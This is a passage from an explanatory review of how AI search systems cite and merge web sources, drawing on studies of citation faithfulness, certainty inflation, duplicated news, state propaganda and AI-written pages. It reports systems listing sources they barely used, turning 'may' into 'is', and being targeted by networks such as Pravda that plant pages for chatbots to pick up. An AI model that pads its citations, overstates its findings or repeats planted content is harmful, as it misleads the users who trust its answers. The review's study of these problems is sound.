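The test couldn't show whether the model also checks what the document says about the name. In these examples, the relevant document mentioned Uganda and the unrelated one mentioned something else, so matching names was enough to get the right result. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would test this better. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how it produces the answer itself.

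Documents can also influence a model without determining its answer. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that named a footballer's old club, along with a current Wikipedia page that named the new one. When Qwen3-8B wrongly chose the old club, the new one had often ranked higher in the later stages of processing, until the order reversed near the end. Such cases don't fit a simple division between claims from memory and claims from documents.

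Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using rewards for correct answers. None of the agents was less likely than Qwen2.5-7B to follow a planted phrase, and one was slightly more likely to on one dataset. The rewards did not depend on whether the agent cited the document it had used. The agents were given fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

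### Does a reader need to know?

Someone who reads in an AI answer that dandelions regrow from broken roots, and then finds the same claim on a university's page, has good reason to believe it, even if the model didn't learn it from that page. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) similarly say in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that question answering and fact-checking need sources that support a claim, while finding the cause of a model's errors also requires knowing which sources influenced it.

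In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add citations afterwards, and they recommend the second kind for high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law. Human judges found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Citing afterwards also found more of the relevant sources, although citing while writing was more precise on a fact-checking dataset. But the study did not measure faithfulness, and Wallat and colleagues consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design.

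A supporting source establishes a claim only if the collection it comes from is good. Worledge and colleagues say that one source can be enough if the whole collection is trustworthy, up to date and free of contradictions. The web meets none of these conditions, so on many questions a system can find a page that supports a false answer, especially if it starts with the answer and then searches for pages that agree with it.

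Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* explains why it matters whether the evidence or the conclusion came first. Suppose someone wants to know which of two boxes contains a diamond. An honest investigator examines the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so different signs on the boxes would have led to a different conclusion. An arguer who works for whichever box owner pays more writes the conclusion first and then looks for evidence to support it, so the conclusion shows only which owner paid more. The arguer's evidence may all be true, but a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, points out that the arguer doesn't have to mention everything they know.

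A citation is weaker evidence for a claim if the system went looking for pages that agree with it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each page on a subject has a 60% chance of supporting a claim if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, independently of the other pages. A reader who starts out 50% sure and finds support on one randomly chosen page should become 86% sure. If the system instead searches ten pages and cites any that agrees, it will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but it will also find one 65% of the time if the claim is false, so the reader should become only 61% sure.

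A supporting citation is still some evidence for a claim. The model's memory is also more reliable than someone hired to argue for the claim, and if a good page independently agrees with it, the reader has two reasons to believe the claim. But the model may have learned the claim from that same page during training, in which case the reader has only one.

Even with a faithful citation, a model can take its answer from one bad page and ignore nine good ones. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the same point about longer research reports, which can cite every source accurately and still mislead through their choice of evidence. For someone checking a single claim, the quality of the cited page and what other pages say matter more than whether the model used that page.

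A claim's origin matters more when the source changes. If a publisher corrects a mistake on a page, an answer that depends on that page can improve the next time someone asks, but an answer from the model's memory may stay the same, as the Seljuk date did.

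## What is lost when several sources are merged into one answer?

Most grounded answers draw on several pages, so even if a system used every page it cites, a reader may not be able to tell what came from where. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to spray a weedkiller called Clovarin on a lawn. (The product, the pages and the answer are all invented.) The system finds three pages:

| Page | What it contains |
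|---|---|
| Notice from the national pesticide agency, April 2023 | Clovarin may harm bees if people spray it on flowering clover. Tests are continuing. |
| Report in a local newspaper, June 2025 | The town council stopped spraying Clovarin in its parks last month. |
| Forum post by a beekeeper, no date | I've sprayed Clovarin for six years and never lost a hive. |

The system writes, "Clovarin harms bees, which is why councils have stopped using it." A single link after the sentence opens a list of all three pages.

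The merged answer changes the agency's "may harm" to "harms" and drops the condition about flowering clover. It doesn't show that the warning dates from 2023, when the agency was still running tests. It also turns one council into several. The agency, the reporter and the beekeeper share one link, so the reader can't tell who said what, and the beekeeper disagrees with the sentence that cites the post. The answer adds the words "which is why", but the newspaper gave no reason for the council's decision, which may have been about money.

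### How "may" becomes "is"

Models often lose qualifications even when they summarise a single document. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: leaving out how many people, or which people, it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

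In one abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Changing the past tense to the present made a result about one group of women at one time read as a general claim. The model also presented an association as a cause, which was not one of the three changes the researchers counted.

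Only 20 of 100 medical abstracts stated a conclusion in one of the broader forms. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised all three numbers further. Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice the original number, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference.

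*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended its broad readings of scientific claims by citing related findings. The researchers didn't assess whether the evidence justified those readings. But even if a broader conclusion is right, someone who asks what one study found gets an inaccurate account of that study.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and looked only at certainty. The models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings or rewrote them as news, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences, and rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but in the news task the full-size GPT-5.4 lowered it in about 31% of sentences and raised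 it in 15%.

The human raters often disagreed about which version was more certain, so these rates are rough. Belem and colleagues also had models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what a search system does. Between 11% and 23% of the claims became more certain, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers checked this version of their method less thoroughly against human judgments.

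Simple fixes have had mixed results. Instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty of the original reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words less random. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero because broad conclusions were 76% less likely at zero than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often at zero. The two groups tested different models and measured different things, so a low temperature may help with one problem and worsen the other.

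Repeated rewriting can add to the loss. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after the first paraphrase, and 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. A search system may likewise summarise a news story that already summarises a press release.

The page an AI system reads may also state findings more strongly than the underlying research does. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one model judged the main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. AI-assisted writing may have caused this, but the comparison can't rule out other causes.

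### Who wrote it, and when

Some contradictions disappear once a reader knows the dates. Pages about Cleveland, Wisconsin, give different population figures because they describe different years, so an answer that gives one number without a year leaves out the explanation.

The sources' dates aren't always available. For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 queries to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, and analysed 160,860 citations. They could calculate the age of only about 63% of the cited pages. Among those with dates, the median age was 18 days for the most time-sensitive queries and 101 days for the least time-sensitive.

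The same study distinguishes sources that a system only lists from those whose content it uses in the answer. DeepSeek and Yuanbao place citation markers in their text, and 39.3% of the sources they listed had no marker in the answer. (The paper's averages per answer, 3.5 of 10.5 sources, imply a third instead.) Across all four platforms, 55.1% of citations were "nominal", meaning the answer made little identifiable use of the cited page. A long list of sources can therefore make an answer look more broadly researched than it is.

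The researchers work for companies, including one whose tool monitors AI search. A language model assigned these labels by rating how similar the answer was to each page, so a page that supplied one important number might score low, and a high score doesn't prove that the answer drew on the page.

Models can take account of who wrote something without telling the reader. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from different kinds of sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. If a system uses such a preference to choose between two conflicting pages and then states the result as plain fact, the reader doesn't learn which page it chose or that the pages disagreed. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a list of questions about summaries, and one checks for this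 by asking whether a claim that belonged to a particular person or study now reads as general consensus.

### When the pages disagree

In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated (*ConflictScore*, 2026). It answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. An audit that accepts a claim when at least one page supports it would have passed this answer.

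The researchers gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 disputed questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject of each. For 50% to 56% of the claims in the reports, at least one page supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts changed these shares by less than two percentage points.

The measure can be unfair to a balanced report, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model writes that some experts think cats understand human emotions and others don't, the scoring may split the sentence into two claims and find a page that contradicts each one. So the figures don't show that half of the claims were one-sided. A second score suggests that the models' claims mostly matched the majority view. On average, no more than about a third of the pages that took a position on a disputed claim contradicted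 it.

The researchers also chose questions on which sources were known to conflict. Conflicts were much rarer in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews.

### Claims that no source makes

A model can report two facts correctly and still make a false claim by joining them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a summary that adds a plausible cause to a reported event. Every name in the summary may be right, but the source doesn't support the cause.

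In the Clovarin answer, the agency's notice roughly supports the first half of the sentence and the newspaper report supports the second, but nothing supports the "which is why" that joins them. An auditor who splits the sentence into atomic claims may get one claim about bees and another about councils but lose the connection between them, which makes such errors hard to count.

*Training-Free Interventions* suggests a better test for a sentence with two clauses and two sources. The sources together should support the whole sentence, and each should contribute something to it. The Clovarin sentence fails the first requirement because of the missing reason, and the second because the beekeeper's post contributes nothing.

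Combining sources is sometimes reasonable. If one page lists a product's ingredients and another reports that France has banned products containing one of them, a model can conclude that the product is banned in France, though neither page states this. A reader can easily check that reasoning if each fact has its own link. With one link for the whole sentence, the reader first has to work out which page supports which part, and may not notice that a step is missing.

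### Three pages with one origin

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their writers found the information independently. If a reader is 50% sure of a claim and one supporting page multiplies the odds that it is true by six, the reader should become 86% sure. Three independent pages like this would multiply the odds by 216, which should make the reader 99.5% sure. But if two of the pages were copied from the third, the reader should stay at 86%.

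*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a practical test that traces each page's support for a claim back to its "evidence root". Two articles based on the same press release share one root, however different their wording, while accounts from two reporters who each witnessed the same event have separate roots.

News articles at different outlets often come from the same source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because they had only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed copies in the rest. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from a shared news agency, 40 from outlets with the same owner, 22 from syndication and eight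 from press releases. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing such text hardly changed the overall share. The Tow Center found that chatbots also cite such copies.

Rewriting makes a shared origin much harder to detect. The same software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten.

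The researchers then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They made up 80 false claims about invented people and presented each in one or more reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are reprints | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
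| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no other information about these people, so it was not unreasonable for them to give some weight to agreement between outlets. But adding a note that all three reports were the same story barely changed how often the two smaller models accepted the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed that note completely, yet it accepted every claim when the reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% with a note that they were rewrites of one story. Ten copies persuaded the two smaller models less often than three did. All four models are small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

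Repetition can also outweigh the quality of a source. Schuster found that repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference for institutional sources. Zhen and colleagues found a related pattern in commercial systems, where answers named 2.1% of the brands that appeared in one cited source and 59.9% of those that appeared in at least eleven. The pattern held after they accounted for how common each brand was overall. However, they didn't check whether the sources were independent, and some brands may appear on many pages because many people have tested and liked them.

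### AI paraphrases of one message

Someone who wants a false claim to look widely shared can use a language model to write many versions of it. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,200 American adults in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They preregistered their hypotheses and design.

Researchers took messages that people had copied and pasted across Twitter and used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them. The messages came from two campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other that elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. One group of participants saw sets of posts that were mostly word-for-word copies, another saw mostly paraphrases, and a control group saw other posts.

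Neither the copies nor the paraphrases significantly raised belief in the false claims overall. In an exploratory analysis, the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the result was only just significant (p = .046).

Compared with the control group, people who saw the paraphrases thought more others agreed with the campaign's broader story (p = .022). The copies had no significant effect. But the paraphrase and copy groups didn't differ significantly from each other either (p = .49), so the experiment doesn't establish that paraphrasing creates a stronger impression of consensus than copying.

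People who saw the paraphrases were about as willing to share a post as the control group, while those who saw the copies were less willing. The difference between paraphrases and copies was again not statistically significant (p = .075). Participants also saw both kinds of post as strong attempts to persuade them.

The experiment may have understated the effect on belief because both campaigns were already well known, average belief was low (about 2.5 on a six-point scale for the exact claims), and participants saw the posts in a single session. Participants could also see the repetition. If an AI answer merged the same posts into one sentence with several citations, readers would have to open the links to notice that the posts made the same point in nearly the same way.

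### Merging without hiding the differences

A model could have merged the Clovarin pages like this, with a link after each sentence: "In 2023 the pesticide agency warned that Clovarin may harm bees if sprayed on flowering clover, and its tests were still under way. A beekeeper on a forum reports no losses in six years. One town council stopped using it in 2025, but the local paper gave no reason."

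The reader learns more from this than from any one of the three pages, including how thin the evidence is. But it is more than four times as long as the original answer and gives no simple verdict. Some readers would prefer the original, since people in Łajewska and Balog's study often trusted the worse of two answers when it was clearer or easier to act on.

Combining sources can also reveal things that no single source contains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how this can suggest new hypotheses by connecting separate bodies of research. For this to work, a system has to tell consensus from repetition and avoid counting several papers on the same dataset as independent evidence.

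Researchers have designed systems that keep information about whether sources agree, conflict or share an origin. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes one that marks each piece of evidence as supporting, opposing or limiting a conclusion. It records a disagreement when studies conflict under comparable conditions, and separately describes differences that come from the studies' contexts. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts disagreement between retrieved passages into a measure of uncertainty before the model writes. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) presents a scheme that raises a claim's rating when independent sources agree, but not when the agreeing sources share an origin or come from the same family of models.

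Removing copies before a model judges the evidence seems to help a lot. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the language model phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Before this change, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. Afterwards, it accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by AI rewrites, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. To catch the rewrites, the researchers checked how many of a report's names were missing from an earlier, similar report. When the rewriter added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. The check also recognised only 17% of real news articles that drew on the same source as another article.

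Pointing out disagreements between sources to a model can also improve its answers. Liu and colleagues gave four models multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, along with ten Google results for each question. They then showed the models where the results conflicted and asked them to answer again. Accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher than with ordinary retrieval, and about 1 to 2 points higher than when the models were just asked to pay attention to the evidence. For example, one model first answered "What is the biggest university in the country?" with the University of Phoenix. After it was shown the conflicting pages, it switched to the correct answer, which was that it depends on the country.

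The same method sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because four of the retrieved pages said that chewing it is also illegal.

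## Can an answer match its sources and still be false?

The model that changed its answer about chewing gum in Singapore was following its sources. Four of the pages it had retrieved wrongly stated that chewing gum is illegal there. The model's wrong answer would have passed an audit of citation support, because such audits compare an answer with its sources. If a source is mistaken, a system that reports it accurately repeats the mistake.

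The better systems usually report their sources accurately. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news, and four of the six scored above 90%. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it. More than 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong page or nothing relevant. However, the wrong page was often an accurate report with different details. BBC stories are also easy for a search engine to find, while other questions lead to pages that are themselves false.

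### How bad pages get in

Some false pages are jokes, and an AI answer can repeat them as fact. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. Only one of its several cited sources, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, contained this claim. Grossman, Liu and colleagues recorded the answer during a large comparison of AI and ordinary search, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Someone who follows the account would get the joke, but a passage taken from the post may not show that it is one.

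Other pages were correct when written but are now out of date. When GPT-5.6 Luna made its mistake about the head of PayPal, it linked to an old article on PayPal's own site. For time-sensitive questions, the number of pages cited by the Chinese systems that Zhen and colleagues studied halved with every 39 days or so of page age, so answers about fast-changing subjects still draw on some pages that are months old.

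An answer can match its sources and still be false when the only people who have written about a claim are those who want others to believe it. Researchers call this lack of credible information a data void. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a false story that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

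Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The difference between subjects was larger, with a rate of 35% for claims about Taiwan and 20% for claims about the West. The researchers think this is because foreign media report little Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply much of what a search finds. With only five claims on each subject, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

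Governments and companies also plant pages hoping that AI systems will repeat them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda spreads false claims more to influence chatbots than to influence human readers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

How well this works is disputed. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found little evidence that the flood of articles had manipulated chatbots. The researchers, working from Manchester and Bern, gave 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The study attributes such references to data voids. Grooming and data voids are compatible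 explanations, since a planted page is most likely to reach an answer when it has few competitors. But if the voids matter most, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects may do more good than hunting for planted ones.

Web search exposed chatbots to these pages and made them less likely to decline a question. NewsGuard's yearly tests, as The Decoder reports them, found that ten leading chatbots refused to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Among only the questions they answered, the share rose from about 26% to 35%. So if the refused questions were no harder than the others, about half of the overall increase came from answering more questions and half from repeating false claims more often when they answered. The chatbots also debunked false claims correctly more often. Axios' *Popular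 chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

### Does the model discount an unreliable source?

A careful reader gives a surprising figure less weight when it comes from an unfamiliar site than when it comes from a trusted newspaper. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They asked a model for a number, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, and recorded its estimate. Then they told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The site's figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct number.

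Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, how far the models moved their estimates had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the same claim came from two sites, models moved their estimates further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, barely more than chance.

Larger and newer models were better at keeping a correct estimate, but no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct estimates, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. Asking models to rate the site's reliability first helped a little. They then changed their estimates more for sites they had rated highly, but their ratings agreed only moderately with those of experts (0.41), so the correlation between the size of the change and the site's actual reliability rose only to 0.09.

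The test may underestimate the models. Reliable sites supplied false figures as often as unreliable ones did, and a model that recognises an absurd figure should ignore it, whoever published it. Schuster's models did favour institutional sources, so models may be better at distinguishing between kinds of sources than between reliable and unreliable news sites.

### AI text as evidence for AI answers

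Some of the pages AI systems cite are also AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of the pages, or about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

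An error on such a page can later be cited as evidence for the same error. Suppose a chatbot writes that household vinegar kills weeds without harming grass, and a gardening site publishes the text unchecked. A search engine indexes the page, another AI system retrieves it, and the next person who asks gets the same false advice with a citation. If other sites reword and publish that answer, later searches find several pages that seem to confirm one another. From the second answer onwards, an audit would find that the sources support the false claim.

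Plenty of AI-generated text is available to feed this cycle. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Among the pages Pangram flagged, 28 came from factually.co, whose homepage describes it as an "AI-powered research tool" and states that "Accuracy is hard." Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini used Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, more than ordinary Google Search did for questions about American politicians.

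AI-written text can be accurate, and the pages flagged by the AI-text detector Pangram included papers in the US National Institutes of Health's research archive. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate or trace where their claims came from. Their audit shows that AI answers draw on AI-written text, but nobody knows how much error that text adds.

The 16% also depends on the detector. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers had assembled. It did much worse on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, where it missed 31%. If s is the true share of AI pages, then

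share flagged = s × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − s) × false alarm rate.

If Pangram misses 31% of AI-written pages and never flags human ones, a flagged share of 16% implies a true share of about 23%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human pages, the true share would be about 17%, and if it wrongly flagged 10% of them, the true share would be about 10%. The human test texts all dated from before 2022, and a detector may raise more false alarms on current writing that people have tidied up with AI. The miss rate is also uncertain because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, which is reasonable if false alarms are as rare as in their test.

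### Fifteen state-backed falsehoods

Despite all these bad pages, chatbots mostly resisted propaganda in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had recently spread and wrote two English questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

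An answer counted as a debunk if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots did all three about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages (15%).

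A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page could pass even if a reader might click on a bad link. This lenient rule makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, and if it accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three did as well as the chatbots. With only 15 stories, a few difficult ones could also have a large effect on the results.

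The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links, and the results varied greatly by company. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half, and most of them failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

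Some of the chatbots' best answers included where a claim came from. Asked how many people had signed the Taiwanese petition, ChatGPT replied that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". Meta AI, by contrast, credited a story about wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI made this mistake because pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. It didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Sources also seemed to matter for Claude, whose failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did.

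Other tests had worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. NPR judged only the central claims of each story, so an answer with a mistake elsewhere could still pass. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary news questions correctly fell to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A small altered detail may be harder to catch than a well-known propaganda story, because nobody has written a page correcting it.

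### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has tested how publishing a fact check affects AI answers. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In August, Full Fact announced that it had found 39 major errors in the first five months.

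Thirty-three of these entries came before their fact-checks were published and six after, and a single entry often covers several models. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, then corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still called the image real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

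Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. At least 27 of the 33 earlier errors concern a picture or video, which a model can misidentify without reading any false page. One error clearly came from bad sources. A Gemini model claimed that the King had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles.

Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used their developer services, which differ from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models it used were out of date and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims in Google's own test. But the fact-checks were already online by then, so Google's test can't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

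Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had addressed. Fact-checkers may choose better-known claims, which could be easier to reject even without a fact-check. Full Fact's before-and-after cases make it more plausible that fact-checkers' articles themselves help. But Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that chatbots struggled even though nearly 99% of the sources they cited had a good credibility rating.

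### Old and new conspiracy theories

The amount of debunking available may also explain a difference between two conspiracy theories in an Australian study. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, September 2026) describes a week of Google searches from January 2026. Some were about "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft trails are secret attempts to change the weather or climate. Others were about "15-minute cities", a planning approach that puts daily needs close to home, which conspiracy theorists consider a plot to control residents. For each subject, the researchers searched in both neutral terms and the language of believers.

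Overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrail theory, which dates from the 1990s and which Google has faced criticism for promoting since 2015. On the newer theory, 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Most Overviews that responded to a believer's search debunked the theory, but often just called it misinformation without explaining why.

Searching for "15 minute city segregation" produced a noticeably different Overview from searching for "15-minute cities". Google told The Conversation, which first published the researchers' article, that Overviews, like ordinary search, try to match web content to the words people type. Someone who already half believes a theory is therefore more likely to get pages its supporters wrote. The study covers only two theories, and deciding whether an Overview describes a controversy or lends it legitimacy takes judgement.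 The ordinary results for the same searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

### Are AI answers worse than the results they replace?

AI answers and ordinary search draw on very different pages. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the sources with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

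similarity = pages in both lists / pages in either list.

Overviews and ordinary results had an average overlap score of 0.18, which is what two lists of ten pages would score if they shared three (3/17). Gemini scored 0.16 against ordinary results and 0.11 against Overviews, although Google makes all three. A low score doesn't mean that one list is worse. By another measure of overlap, Google's and Bing's ordinary results had even less in common.

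Ordinary search was more likely than AI answers to return established sites, including government and educational ones. Its first result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, because they block the Google crawler that supplies it. AI answers were not significantly more likely to use sites with security threats or similar problems. A little-known site may also belong to a specialist.

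The differences in credibility are small. For questions about American politicians, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search were rated questionable, compared with 11.4% in Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Only about half of the sources had a rating. Xu and colleagues' scores also showed no clear advantage for either Overviews or ordinary results.

The AI tools' sources were less stable than ordinary search results, though. When the same search was run twice, the two lists of sources had a similarity of 0.78 in ordinary search, 0.66 in AI Overviews and 0.46 in Gemini. Small edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also altered the Overviews' sources more than the ordinary results. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different evidence. On debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots, about a third of Overviews opened with a yes or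 a no.

Slightly weaker sources don't necessarily produce worse answers, because a model can compare pages and reject a claim that a search engine would list. This is probably why chatbots did well in NPR's test even though AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines returned them. Chatbots can also find a correction in a language the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. For well-publicised falsehoods, the evidence favours a chatbot with web search over a page of links, but it doesn't favour every summary that a search engine puts above those links.

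People who used chatbots for research learned about as much as people who used search engines. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomised trials by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 2,858 participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines before and after doing research. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. There are plenty of reliable pages on all four subjects, so we can't tell from these trials which tool serves people better when most of the pages a search finds are wrong.

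## Do readers check the sources, and do citations change what they trust?

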